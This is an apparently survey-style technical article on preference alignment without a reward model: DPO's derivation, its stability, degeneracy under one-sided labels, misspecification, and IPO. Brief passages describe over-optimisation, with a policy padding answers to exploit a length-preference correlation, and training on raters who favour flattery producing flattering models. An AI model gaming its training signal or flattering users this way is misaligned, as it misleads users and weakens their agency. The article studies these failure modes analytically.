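# Stability and convergence of preference-based alignment methods that use no separate reward model

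## What preference training without a reward model is, and what "stable" can mean

Preference-based alignment means training a language model on human judgements about which of two answers is better. In the older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first use the judgements to fit a reward model, a separate network that gives each answer a numerical score, and then train the language model to produce answers that score well. Direct alignment methods leave out the reward model and train the language model on the judgements themselves. The best known is Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) presented as a stable and computationally light alternative to RLHF. Researchers have since published many variants. How stable these methods are depends on which of several meanings of "stable" is intended.

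### Policies and preference pairs

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, which often exceeds 50,000 tokens (Srivastava and Aggarwal, 2025, *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models*). The probability of a whole answer y to a prompt x, written π(y|x), is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that assigns probabilities to actions in a given situation. Here the policy is the language model, treated as a probability distribution over answers to a prompt. Training changes that distribution, and because the probabilities must add up to one, making some answers more likely makes others less likely.

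A model that has only learned to predict text can imitate both good and bad writing. Rafailov and colleagues give the example of a misconception held by half of all people, which a model should be able to recognise but should not assert in half of its answers. Supervised fine-tuning narrows the model's behaviour by training it further on demonstrations, which are prompts paired with good answers. The fine-tuned model usually serves as the reference policy, the model that later training starts from or stays close to.

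Someone has to write the demonstrations, though, and people often find it easier to pick the better of two answers than to write the ideal one. Preference training therefore uses preference pairs, each made up of a prompt and two answers, one labelled preferred and the other rejected. The label can come from a human rater, another AI model or an automatic check. It contains very little information. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) describes a rater who compares two answers to a medical question and picks the more cautious one over a shorter one that omits a critical caveat. The label records which answer won, but not how much the rater valued caution or brevity, or how they would judge two longer answers.

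### The Bradley-Terry model and the RLHF objective

To turn such labels into a training signal, most methods assume the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It gives each answer a hidden reward r(x, y) and makes the chance of preferring one answer depend only on the difference in reward:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

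Here σ is the logistic function. If two responses have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A reward gap of 1 gives the higher-reward response a 73% chance, and a gap of 3 gives it a 95% chance.

Adding the same amount to the reward of every answer to a prompt doesn't change the win probabilities in this formula, so comparisons reveal only relative quality. No finite reward gap gives a probability of 100%, so if one answer wins every comparison in the data, only an infinite gap fits exactly. The model also rules out preference cycles, in which people usually prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, because it ranks all answers by a single number. A group can produce such cycles even when every member is consistent.

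In the first stage of RLHF, developers adjust the reward model's scores until the Bradley-Terry formula makes the observed labels as probable as possible. In the second stage they train the policy to maximise the RLHF objective:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D},\, y \sim \pi}\; r(x,y) \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

The left-hand term is the average reward of the policy's own answers to prompts from the data set. The right-hand term is the KL penalty, which penalizes the policy for moving away from the reference policy. The KL divergence is the average, over the policy's answers, of the logarithm of π(y|x) divided by π_ref(y|x). An answer that is ten times as probable as under the reference policy therefore contributes a penalty of 2.3 times beta, or 0.23 units of reward when beta is 0.1, one of the values Rafailov and colleagues tried.

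A larger beta keeps the policy closer to its starting point and limits how far it moves towards the highest-scoring answers. The penalty is used because the reward model is accurate only for answers resembling those it was fitted on. Among very different answers, some bad ones will get high scores, and without the penalty the policy would drift towards them. The penalty also keeps the policy from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers.

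### Why researchers wanted to drop the reward model

Most of the problems arise in the second stage. Text consists of discrete tokens, so developers cannot simply differentiate the reward through the generated answer. They have relied instead on reinforcement learning, usually Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). The policy generates answers, the reward model scores them, and another network, the critic, estimates the expected score. Training then raises the probability of answers that score above the estimate, with a limit on the size of each step.

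PPO requires at least four models in memory: the policy, the frozen reference policy, the reward model and the critic. *Efficient RLHF* (Santacroce, Lu and colleagues, 2023) puts the requirement at more than three times the memory of supervised fine-tuning. For a model with 7 billion parameters, the researchers estimated about 220 gigabytes even when processing one example at a time, while each of their processors held 80 gigabytes. But when they froze the main networks and trained only small added matrices, a technique called LoRA, PPO needed less memory than ordinary supervised fine-tuning, which weakens the case for dropping the reward model to save memory.

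Sensitivity to tuning was harder to fix. Santacroce and colleagues called PPO's performance highly inconsistent across implementations, and on a data set of technical questions their policies often repeated their own answers, despite several attempts to prevent it. *Investigating on RLHF methodology* (2024) describes how another team had steadied PPO by rescaling the reward scores with a moving average. But the rescaling also kept the size of the updates roughly constant throughout training, and the model gradually deteriorated late in the run. Rafailov and colleagues traced part of the difficulty to noisy gradient estimates. Without a good baseline for the expected reward, the direction of each update varies widely depending on which answers are sampled.

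In *Lecture 6* of a course on RLHF, Lambert recalls that when DPO appeared in May 2023, many groups were struggling to reproduce RLHF in the open, and most "aligned" open models had gone through supervised fine-tuning alone. DPO needs only the policy and the frozen reference policy, and its loss is a classification loss on preference pairs. This let small teams run experiments they could not have run with RLHF.

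### Offline and on-policy data

Dropping the reward model changes which answers the policy learns from. PPO uses on-policy data, which are answers sampled from the model being trained, although the reward model that scores them was trained on older comparisons. Standard DPO uses only offline data, which are preference pairs collected before training began, so the policy generates no answers during training.

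The recipe of Rafailov and colleagues begins by sampling both answers from the reference policy, so that the data at least match the starting point. They departed from this in their own experiments, as most users of the method do, because they reused public data. Their summarisation comparisons involved summaries from a different, similarly trained model. For dialogue, they used 170,000 conversations whose answers came from an unidentified large model. They first fine-tuned their dialogue model on the preferred answers so that the reference policy would more closely resemble the source of the data.

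Such mismatches matter because the policy's distribution changes during training. The policy may start to give styles or kinds of answer that were rare in the comparisons, and its behaviour there is extrapolation. Researchers use the term coverage for how well the sampled answers represent those that the target policy would give. Lambert contrasts DPO, where the data set and beta together fix in advance the solution that training aims for, with online reinforcement learning, which uses a fresh batch for each step and can adjust the KL penalty during the run.

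Developers can also use direct methods online by repeatedly sampling new pairs from the current policy, getting them labeled and training on them. Human labels are expensive at that pace, so the labels often come from a scoring model. Training then depends on a learned judge again and inherits its errors, even if no reward appears in the loss.

### Five questions inside "stable"

Rafailov and colleagues use "stable" to describe DPO as a whole, and also to describe win rates that stay fairly level during training. When they call PPO unstable, they mean the variance of its gradient estimates. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) lists better training stability among DPO's advantages but does not tie it to one measurement. At least five questions need to be kept separate: whether the loss settles, whether training reaches the intended policy, whether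 repeated rounds settle, whether the result survives noisy labels and changed settings, and whether quality holds as training continues.

The loss is the number that training drives down. Whether it settles is the easiest thing to check, but also the least informative. A training curve shows whether the loss settles in one run, and a proof can establish that it does for a whole class of problems. DPO's loss on a pair of answers depends on a margin, which measures how far training has shifted the policy towards the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. The loss is 0.31 at a margin of 1, 0.007 at 5, and 0.00005 at 10. The curve looks flat between margins of 5 and 10 even though the margin doubles, so a flat curve is poor evidence that the policy has stopped changing.

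A settled loss does not show whether training has reached the intended policy, which is the one that maximises the RLHF objective for the raters' true reward. Nobody can observe that reward in ordinary data, so researchers rely mostly on proofs, under assumptions such as the Bradley-Terry model and good coverage. Experiments help when researchers construct the reward themselves. Rafailov and colleagues did this with film reviews, using a sentiment classifier both to label the pairs and as the true reward. They could then measure reward and KL divergence directly across 22 training runs, but the classifier's labels were far more regular than human ones.

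When training is repeated in rounds, each round can converge even if the sequence of policies does not. Suppose people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. A policy trained to beat A will give C, the next will give B to beat C, and the one after that will return to A. Some proofs show that the policy itself eventually settles, which is called last-iterate convergence, while others show only that the average over all rounds does. This matters in practice because a developer normally releases one policy, not an average of many. Training experiments can test a handful of rounds, but they cannot show what would happen in the long run.

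Researchers test robustness to noise and settings in controlled training experiments, where they flip a known share of labels or vary beta, the learning rate and the random seed. Noise matters because people often disagree about which response is better. When Rafailov and colleagues had people compare DPO's summaries with PPO's best ones, two people judging the same pair agreed only 65% of the time. Agreement rose to 87% when one of the summaries came from PPO at a setting that made it much worse. Early accounts conflict on how hard it was to find good settings. Rafailov and colleagues reported strong results with virtually no tuning, but Lambert remembers that people needed until about the autumn of 2023 to find data and settings that made DPO work. The two accounts are compatible if the original tasks were forgiving. Those tasks were sentiment, summarisation and single-turn dialogue, on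 models of up to 6 billion parameters. Developers' reports on released models add evidence from larger systems, though they seldom include failed runs.

Quality can also fall while the training objective keeps improving, which is called over-optimisation. In Zhao's example, raters prefer detailed answers because the terse ones leave out important qualifications, but training picks up the correlation between length and preference, and the policy starts to pad its answers. To detect over-optimisation, researchers must score successive checkpoints with something other than the training objective. Rafailov and colleagues did this for dialogue, with GPT-4 as judge, and found a slight decline late in training that they flagged as possible over-optimisation. However, under a simple prompt, GPT-4 favoured longer and more repetitive summaries than people did, so it could have missed padding in the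 dialogue responses. Head-to-head comparisons of methods depend on the same kind of judge and have the same weakness.

### Approval and user agency

User agency is a person's capacity to form their own judgements and goals and to act on them. It concerns what becomes of the person over time, including after the conversation ends.

A preference label records which answer a rater liked better on reading it. That answer is often also the more helpful one, since a clear and accurate answer both pleases people and helps them decide. But a student may prefer a finished essay to questions that would help them work out an argument, and someone weighing a hard decision may prefer agreement to hearing a consideration they had overlooked. In many data sets, the rater is a hired annotator who will never live with the consequences of the advice.

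Stability in any of the five senses does not close this gap. If raters favour flattering answers, a method that recovers their preferences exactly in every round will reliably produce flattery. Evidence about agency has to come from usage data and from studies that follow users, for instance by testing whether they can later do the task without help.

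## How DPO is derived, and when it matches training with a reward model

For any reward function, a short formula gives the policy that maximises the RLHF objective. Rafailov and colleagues rearranged this formula so that it gives a reward for any policy, then fitted the policy to preference labels as developers would otherwise fit a reward model. The algebra is exact, but whether DPO produces the same policy as RLHF depends on the labels, the amount of data and the range of policies the network can represent.

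### From the penalised objective to a loss on pairs

Take one prompt x and a reward function r. Multiply each answer's reference probability by exp(r/β), then rescale so that the results add up to one:

$$\pi_r(y|x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big), \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y} \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)$$

The total Z(x) is the normaliser. Substituting this definition into the RLHF objective for the prompt gives, for every policy π,

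$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\, r(x,y) - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) \;=\; \beta \log Z(x) - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_r)$$

The first term on the right does not depend on the policy. The KL divergence in the second term is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so π_r is the only optimal policy. It is the reference policy reweighted towards answers with higher reward, and a smaller beta makes the reweighting stronger. One extra unit of reward multiplies an answer's odds against another answer by about 2.7 when beta is 1, and by about 22,000 when beta is 0.1.

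Developers cannot simply compute π_r, because Z(x) is a sum over every possible answer. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about 10^470 answers of 100 tokens. Rafailov and colleagues therefore solved the formula for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_r(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The awkward normaliser is still there, but it takes the same value for every answer to the prompt, and the Bradley-Terry model depends only on the difference between two rewards. Subtracting one reward from the other cancels it:

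$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_r(y_1|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1|x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_r(y_2|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2|x)}\right)$$

This expresses the raters' behaviour in terms of the optimal policy and the reference policy alone. What remains is ordinary maximum likelihood. Put the policy in training, π_θ, in the place of π_r, and adjust its weights θ until the observed labels are as probable as possible. Writing y_w for the preferred answer and y_l for the rejected one, the DPO loss is

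$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\,\log \sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_w) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \hat r_\theta(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)}$$

The quantity r̂ is the implicit reward. It is positive when training has made an answer more probable than under the reference policy, and negative when less probable. The difference inside the logistic function is the margin.

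Rafailov and colleagues prove that rewards of this form are as expressive as rewards in general. Reward functions that differ only by an amount that depends only on the prompt predict the same preferences and have the same optimal policy. Every family of such functions includes one that is the implicit reward of some policy. However, the proof assumes that the policy can be any distribution, and real networks can't represent every distribution.

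### What a training step changes

The gradient of the loss shows how each pair moves the weights. With m standing for the pair's margin, it is

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\beta\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sigma(-m)\;\nabla_\theta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w|x)}{\pi_\theta(y_l|x)}\Big]$$

The last factor sets the direction of the update, which is up for the preferred answer and down for the rejected one. The logistic term in front is a weight equal to the probability that the current implicit reward assigns to the wrong order. When training starts from the reference policy, every margin is zero and every pair has weight 0.5. The weight falls to 0.27 at a margin of 1 and to 0.007 at a margin of 5, while a pair misordered by a margin of 1 has weight 0.73. Training therefore concentrates on the pairs that the implicit reward still misorders. The weighting seems to matter in practice, since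 Rafailov and colleagues found that a naive version without it could make the model degenerate.

The weight on a pair stays above zero at any finite margin, so if all the labels favour the same answer, training keeps widening the margin. If raters disagree, the updates can balance. Suppose they choose the first answer 73% of the time. Those labels widen the margin and the other 27% narrow it, and the two effects cancel when the margin is about 1, the reward gap that corresponds to a 73% win rate. DPO recovers reward gaps through this balance, and several of the disputes below are about whether the data allow it.

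### An example with three answers

Suppose a prompt has only three possible answers and beta is 1. The fourth column below comes from the formula for the optimum. Multiplying the reference probabilities by exp(r) gives 0.5, 0.815 and 0.2, and dividing these by their total, 1.515, gives 0.33, 0.54 and 0.13.

| Answer | Reference policy | True reward | Optimum | Another policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
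| A | 0.5 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.033 |
| B | 0.3 | 1 | 0.54 | 0.054 |
| C | 0.2 | 0 | 0.13 | 0.913 |

At the optimum the implicit rewards are −0.42, 0.58 and −0.42. These are the true rewards, each lowered by log Z.

Now suppose raters compare only A with B, as many times as we like. They choose B 73% of the time, so the lowest average loss any policy can reach is 0.58. Both the optimum and the policy in the last column reach it. The last-column policy gives A and B each a tenth of the probability that the optimum gives them, and puts the rest on C. The loss depends only on the margin, which is still 1 because the ratio of B's probability to A's is unchanged. But on the RLHF objective, the optimum scores 0.42, the untrained reference policy scores 0.30, and the policy that nearly always answers C scores −1.15.

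RLHF would have part of the same problem, because these comparisons don't determine the reward model's score for C. But in RLHF's second stage the policy generates answers, and the KL penalty applies to any answer it generates, including C. Giving C a probability of 0.913 would by itself add 1.39 to the divergence. DPO's loss has no such penalty and uses the reference policy only in the probability ratios for answers in the data.

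Comparisons of B with C would expose the bad policy, because its average loss on them would be 2.40, compared with 0.58 for the optimum. Raters needn't judge every pair, as long as some chain of comparisons links each answer to every other. A real prompt has a vast number of possible answers and often only one labelled pair. The starting point of training, the weights shared across all answers, and whatever coverage the data have then constrain the probabilities of the remaining answers.

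### What equivalence requires

The policy that minimises the DPO loss also maximises the RLHF objective for the raters' true reward if three conditions hold. First, the raters' choices follow the Bradley-Terry model. Second, the policy class (every distribution the network can produce at some setting of its weights) contains the optimum. Third, there are enough data to determine all the ratios, with both label orders present in the right proportions. The derivation also assumes that the reference policy gives every answer nonzero probability and that training finds the minimum.

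The Bradley-Terry assumption explains little of the difference between DPO and RLHF, because an RLHF reward model normally relies on it too. Preference cycles therefore mislead both methods, and researchers who wanted to drop the assumption changed the objective itself, as with IPO. DPO and RLHF can produce different results when the conditions on the data or the policy class are not met.

### Labels that run only one way

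Most preference data sets have one label per pair, so the loss is computed as if the preferred answer always wins. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (Fisch, Zayats and colleagues, 2024) analyzes the case where no answer appears in more than one pair and the policy has a separate parameter for every answer. The loss then has no minimum at any finite margin and approaches zero as the odds of the preferred answer over the rejected one grow without limit. A policy reaches that limit by giving every rejected answer zero probability and every preferred answer any positive probability, however small. The remaining probability can go to answers that nobody has rated.

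In the three-answer example, suppose the data contain a single label, B preferred to A. A policy that gives A a probability of one in a billion, B one in a thousand and C the rest has a margin of 14.3 and a loss of 0.0000006. The true optimum has a loss of 0.31 on the same label, so this absurd policy scores much better on the training objective.

Raising beta does not prevent DPO from approaching a degenerate solution. In the RLHF objective, beta sets the penalty for every departure from the reference policy. In DPO's loss, it only rescales the log ratio, so it changes how far the policy has to move to reach a given loss. According to Fisch and colleagues, beta can slow the approach to a degenerate solution but cannot change which solution the policy approaches.

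They also studied gradient descent in a toy language model that draws every token independently from one distribution. Suppose the preferred answer is "the answer is yes" and the rejected one is "the answer is no". The words that both answers share cancel in the loss, so training raises the logit of "yes", lowers that of "no" and leaves the others unchanged. Probability then moves towards "yes yes yes yes", the string made only of the token that most distinguishes the preferred answer. Fisch and colleagues prove that an upper bound on the preferred answer's probability falls during training, and that the preferred answer loses probability faster when the two answers are more alike.

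It is less certain how much of this applies to real models. No language model has a separate parameter for each answer, and developers stop training long before the loss reaches its limit. But a model with billions of parameters, trained on one label per pair, is flexible enough to fit nearly all its labels, so Fisch and colleagues think the setting is more realistic than it looks. The theorem identifies which outcomes the loss permits, but it takes experiments to find out how often training reaches them. Experiments on likelihood displacement show that the probability of preferred answers often falls.

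A reward model fitted to the same labels has the same problem in principle, because a perfect win record implies an infinite reward gap. In practice, however, a reward model produces a finite score, which developers can inspect and regularise before training a policy on it. Fisch and colleagues use this advantage by fitting a reward model first. They then train the policy without reinforcement learning, using a squared loss to match its margins to the differences between the reward model's scores. If the scores are the true rewards and the training pairs cover every possible answer, the policy that minimises this loss also maximises the RLHF objective. This result does not require the Bradley-Terry assumption. In summarisation tests that varied how strongly the labels favoured length, their methods did better than DPO when the data were biased and about as well when they were not.

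### The dispute over the reference policy

A more sweeping claim comes from Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*. They argue that the two methods optimise the same objective only if the reference policy is already good enough. Their starting point is a correct consequence of the formula for the optimum, which they write in terms of the log odds between the two answers:

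$$\log\frac{\pi^*(y_w|x)}{\pi^*(y_l|x)} = \log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l|x)} + \frac{r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)}{\beta}$$

If the reference policy favours the rejected answer too strongly for the reward term to outweigh, the RLHF optimum π* still gives that answer the higher probability. Yang and colleagues say that DPO's derivation relies on the unstated assumption that this never happens, and that when it does, DPO optimises a fundamentally different objective from RLHF.

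The derivation makes no such assumption. The optimal policy can be substituted into the Bradley-Terry model for any reference policy that gives every answer some probability. Wei, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Efficient Direct Primal-Dual Optimization for Constrained Preference Learning*, restate the derivation and note that its two central formulas hold for any reward function. Yang and colleagues concede in their appendix that the substitution works whichever answer the optimum favours. In Appendix F, they add that RLHF also produces a policy that prefers the rejected answer in the same circumstances, and they describe this as the optimal trade-off between reward and the KL penalty. When they derive their alternative to DPO, they write DPO's optimum with exactly the log odds shown above for RLHF.

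DPO and RLHF agree in the following example, although according to the theorem they must differ. Suppose there are two answers, and the reference policy gives the rejected one a probability of 0.9 and the preferred one 0.1. The reward gap is 1 and beta is 1. The RLHF optimum gives them probabilities of 0.77 and 0.23, so it still favours the rejected answer. Raters choose the preferred answer 73% of the time. On those labels, DPO's loss is lowest at a margin of 1, which gives the same policy as RLHF.

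Yang and colleagues start from the RLHF optimum, shift a little probability from the rejected answer to the preferred one, and show that DPO's loss falls. This is true if every label on the pair ranks the two answers in the same order. But the calculation never uses the supposedly bad reference policy, and the same shift would lower the loss even if that policy were excellent. The proof therefore shows only that DPO overshoots the RLHF optimum on one-sided labels, a degeneracy that Fisch and colleagues had already described. When labels occur in both orders in Bradley-Terry proportions, the shift raises the loss. The other half of the theorem, where the methods agree, relies on those proportions, so the two halves assume different data.

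The paper is more useful as a warning that the loss can fall while the rejected answer remains more probable than the preferred one. A positive margin means only that the policy favors the preferred answer more than the reference policy did. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct with beta at 0.1, Yang and colleagues calculate that the RLHF optimum would still make the rejected answer more probable in 45.5% of pairs. The reward term averaged only 0.20, while the log odds under the reference policy had a standard deviation of 47.

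That percentage depends heavily on the scale of the rewards. A reward term of 0.20 at this beta corresponds to a gap of 0.02, at which raters following the Bradley-Terry model would pick the preferred answer 50.5% of the time. A gap of 1 would give a term of 10, and many of the pairs would no longer count as violations. Longer answers also tend to have lower probabilities regardless of quality, so some of these "violations" may occur only because raters preferred the longer text.

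Yang and colleagues are also right that DPO's gradient shrinks as the policy improves on such a pair. If the reference log odds are −47 and beta is 0.1, the policy needs a margin of 4.7 before the two answers are equally likely, and by then the gradient weight has dropped from 0.5 to 0.009. Their remedy, Constrained Preference Optimization, demands an extra margin, which is larger for answers that are improbable under the reference policy. To test it, they degraded the reference model by fine-tuning it on rejected answers from 20% to 40% of the data. Starting from these models, DPO won between 15% and 17% of comparisons on a benchmark that adjusts for length, and their method won between 24% and 28%. This is decent evidence that DPO recovers poorly from a bad start. It is little evidence about whether DPO is equivalent to RLHF, because the comparison included no RLHF run and the new method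 changes the objective by directly rewarding the policy for ranking preferred answers higher.

### When the network cannot represent the optimum

Limits on the policy class make DPO differ from RLHF, even with perfect data. In *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025) assume exact minimisation of the loss and unlimited Bradley-Terry labels in both orders, which rule out the degeneracy of one-sided labels. They prove that DPO then selects the implicit reward, among those the network can express, whose predicted win rates are closest to the raters' true win rates. They measure closeness by KL divergence averaged over pairs, weighted by how often each pair occurs in the data. These weights don't matter if the network can express the true reward, because the fit is perfect. Otherwise the estimation problem is misspecified, so some pairs must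 fit badly, and the weights determine which ones.

Their example has three answers with rewards 2, 3 and 1, here called D, E and F. The reference policy gives each a probability of one third. The policy has a single adjustable number, θ, and its probabilities are proportional to exp(θ), exp(−θ) and 1, so it can raise D only by lowering E. No setting of θ reproduces the true rewards. With beta at 10, the outcome depends on which pair makes up nearly all of the data:

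| Training | D | E | F | Average reward | Reward minus KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (reference policy) | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| DPO, mostly D against F | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 1.97 | 1.94 |
| DPO, mostly D against E | 0.32 | 0.35 | 0.33 | 2.02 | 2.01 |
| DPO, mostly E against F | 0.27 | 0.40 | 0.33 | 2.07 | 1.94 |
| RLHF with the true reward | 0.32 | 0.35 | 0.33 | 2.02 | 2.01 |

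When comparisons of D with F dominate, the labels correctly rank D above F, but this policy can fit them only by raising the probability of D, which lowers that of E, the best answer. DPO then ends with a lower average reward than the model it started from, even though every label is correct and the reference policy covers all the answers equally. When comparisons of E with F dominate, average reward rises, but the policy moves so far that the penalty exceeds the gain. Given an accurate reward, RLHF avoids both errors because it searches for the θ that scores best and doesn't have to reproduce the reward gaps.

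The formal analysis covers large values of beta, where the policy stays near the reference, and the example has only one parameter. A language model has billions, which makes it far more flexible, but it also has vastly more answers to get right. The theorem does not establish how large the misfit is in practice. Gopalan and colleagues offer indirect evidence through a modified method, AuxDPO, which adds an adjustable correction to the implicit reward of each training answer to account for whatever the policy cannot express. A penalty pushes these corrections towards values that would leave the RLHF optimum unchanged.

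Llama-3.1-8B scored 25.4% on MMLU-Pro, a set of hard multiple-choice questions, before preference training. After training on general preference data, it scored 27.1% with DPO and 39.3% with AuxDPO. On the history questions, DPO lowered accuracy from 38.1% to 32.6%, while AuxDPO raised it to 47.4%. However, AuxDPO's corrections also allow training to fit a label without changing the policy, which could help for reasons unrelated to misspecification.

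### When each method has the advantage

RLHF can also fall short because of its reward model. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2025) compares RLHF and DPO under infinite data and exact optimisation, scoring each by the RLHF objective for the true reward. If the reward model can express the true reward and the policy can express the optimum, both methods reach the optimum. If only the policy is too limited, RLHF finds the best policy available and DPO may not. Fresh samples from the current policy do not necessarily help, and Shi and colleagues construct a case in which even a sampling scheme designed for online DPO does not narrow the gap. If only the reward model is too limited, DPO does better because it learns from the preferences without using that model.

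When neither the policy network nor the reward model is expressive enough, either RLHF or DPO can produce the better policy. If the reward model can express exactly the same rewards as the policy does implicitly, RLHF and offline DPO produce equally good policies, and online DPO can outperform both. A separate reward model therefore helps when it can represent or learn something that the policy cannot, not simply because it is separate.

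Shi and colleagues give a reason to expect this. A reward model scores a finished answer, but a policy generates each token before the later ones exist, so its implicit reward must also account for how the reference policy would continue and how well those continuations would score. The policy therefore has a more complicated function to learn than a reward model of the same size. Even if the reward for a full answer depends on only a few simple features, the token-level function can depend on many.

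The extra complexity can also mean that more data is needed. Shi and colleagues construct a task with two-token answers in which only k of d features affect the reward for the first token. With n labelled pairs, reward learning that exploits this simplicity has an error of order k log(d)/n. DPO's error is of order d/n, and no other way of fitting the DPO model can improve on that order. With 1,000 features of which 10 matter, the two numerators are about 69 and 1,000. However, the bound on DPO applies only when n is roughly d² or more, and the fast rate for reward learning requires a computationally hard search over sets of features. The computationally efficient alternative has an error bound that shrinks only as 1/√n, which is no better than DPO's at such sample sizes.

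Their experiments each used GPT-2 Large, a 774-million-parameter model, with three random seeds, and treated an existing harmlessness scorer as the true reward. RLHF beat online DPO when they froze the first half of the policy's layers and gave RLHF the true reward. Online DPO did better when they left the policy unrestricted and weakened the reward model. In a separate test with 1,000 to 9,000 preference pairs, explicit reward learning outperformed DPO's implicit reward as the data became scarcer. The results fit the theory, but they don't show which method does better in ordinary training, because the experimenters deliberately handicapped the policy or the reward model.

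Shi and colleagues also cite the original sentiment experiment, where DPO beat PPO, as a case of a weak reward model. A weak reward model can only partly explain the result, because Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO also beat PPO runs with access to the true reward. PPO evidently did not reach the optimum that these theorems allow RLHF to reach.

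## The other objectives: IPO, KTO, ORPO and SimPO

When every label on a pair favours the same answer, DPO's loss has no minimum at any finite margin, but the loss used by Identity Preference Optimization (IPO) does. Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) learns from single answers marked good or bad, which are cheaper to collect than pairs. Odds Ratio Preference Optimization (ORPO) and Simple Preference Optimization (SimPO) drop the reference policy as well as the reward model. Of the four methods, only IPO still aims at the optimum of an objective with a KL penalty, though with a different reward from DPO's.

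### IPO and the infinite margin

Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, start from a family of objectives. Each takes the probability p that an answer beats a rival, passes it through an increasing function Ψ, and subtracts the KL penalty:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi,\;y'\sim\mu}\,\Psi\big(p(y\succ y'\mid x)\big)\;-\;\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

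Here μ is the distribution that supplied the answers in the data. If Ψ is the log-odds, log(p/(1−p)), and the Bradley-Terry model holds, the optimum is the same as for RLHF and DPO.

The log-odds cause the trouble. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (Wills, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves in general that the prediction that minimises the logistic loss is the log-odds of the preference. When one answer always wins, the log-odds are infinite, and so is the reward gap. The optimal policy multiplies the winner's odds by exp(gap/β), which is then infinite for every β, so the loser gets zero probability even when β is large enough that the policy should hardly move.

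The labels for a pair can be unanimous even when the wider pool of raters disagrees. If 80% of raters prefer one answer and three raters chosen at random judge the pair, there is a 51% chance that all three choose that answer.

IPO sets Ψ(p) = p. An answer's reward is then its average win rate against μ, which lies between 0 and 1, so the KL penalty always has a bounded quantity to work against. Azar and colleagues turn this objective into a squared loss on preference pairs:

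$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{IPO}} = \mathbb{E}\left(\frac{\hat r_\theta(x,y_w) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_l)}{\beta} - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2$$

The implicit reward r̂ is beta times an answer's log ratio, so the first fraction is the difference between the two log ratios. Each label enters the derivation in both orders, with a target of 1/β for the winner over the loser and 0 for the reverse, and the two squares combine into one with a target halfway between. The margin is beta times the difference in log ratios, so the target margin is always 1/2. For a single pair with labels in both orders, the best margins are:

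| Labels favouring the first answer | Best DPO margin | Best IPO margin |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 73% | 1.0 | 0.23 |
| 95% | 2.9 | 0.45 |
| 99% | 4.6 | 0.49 |
| 100% | infinite | 0.50 |

Suppose the reference model gives two answers equal probability and every label prefers the same one. IPO's optimum then gives the preferred answer a probability of 0.51 when beta is 10, 0.62 when it is 1 and 0.99 when it is 0.1, while DPO's optimum gives it a probability of 1 in all three cases.

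Azar and colleagues confirmed the difference by training tiny policies over three answers for 18,000 steps, with ten random seeds. One answer had beaten both others, and DPO moved all the probability to it at every beta they tried. IPO stayed near the reference policy when beta was large. These experiments had no prompts and no language model, so they are better evidence for the algebra than for behaviour at scale.

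### What IPO assumes and what it leaves unsolved

IPO does not need the Bradley-Terry model, because every answer has an average win rate even when preferences form a cycle. Bradley-Terry can also fail without a cycle. Suppose raters choose A over B 73% of the time, and B over C 73% of the time. Bradley-Terry rewards then imply that they choose A over C 88% of the time. If they actually do so 73% of the time, no set of rewards fits all three rates. Wills and colleagues measure the misfit by adding the log-odds around the triangle (here 1 + 1 − 1 = 1). The sum is zero for every triangle exactly when the model holds. They prove that a larger network cannot remove this part of the error.

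However, an answer's average win rate depends on the answers it is compared with. An answer scores well if μ produces weak alternatives, and in reused public data μ is whatever mixture of models produced the answers. The derivation also assumes that both answers in a pair are drawn independently from μ, which fails when a developer picks the best and worst of several samples.

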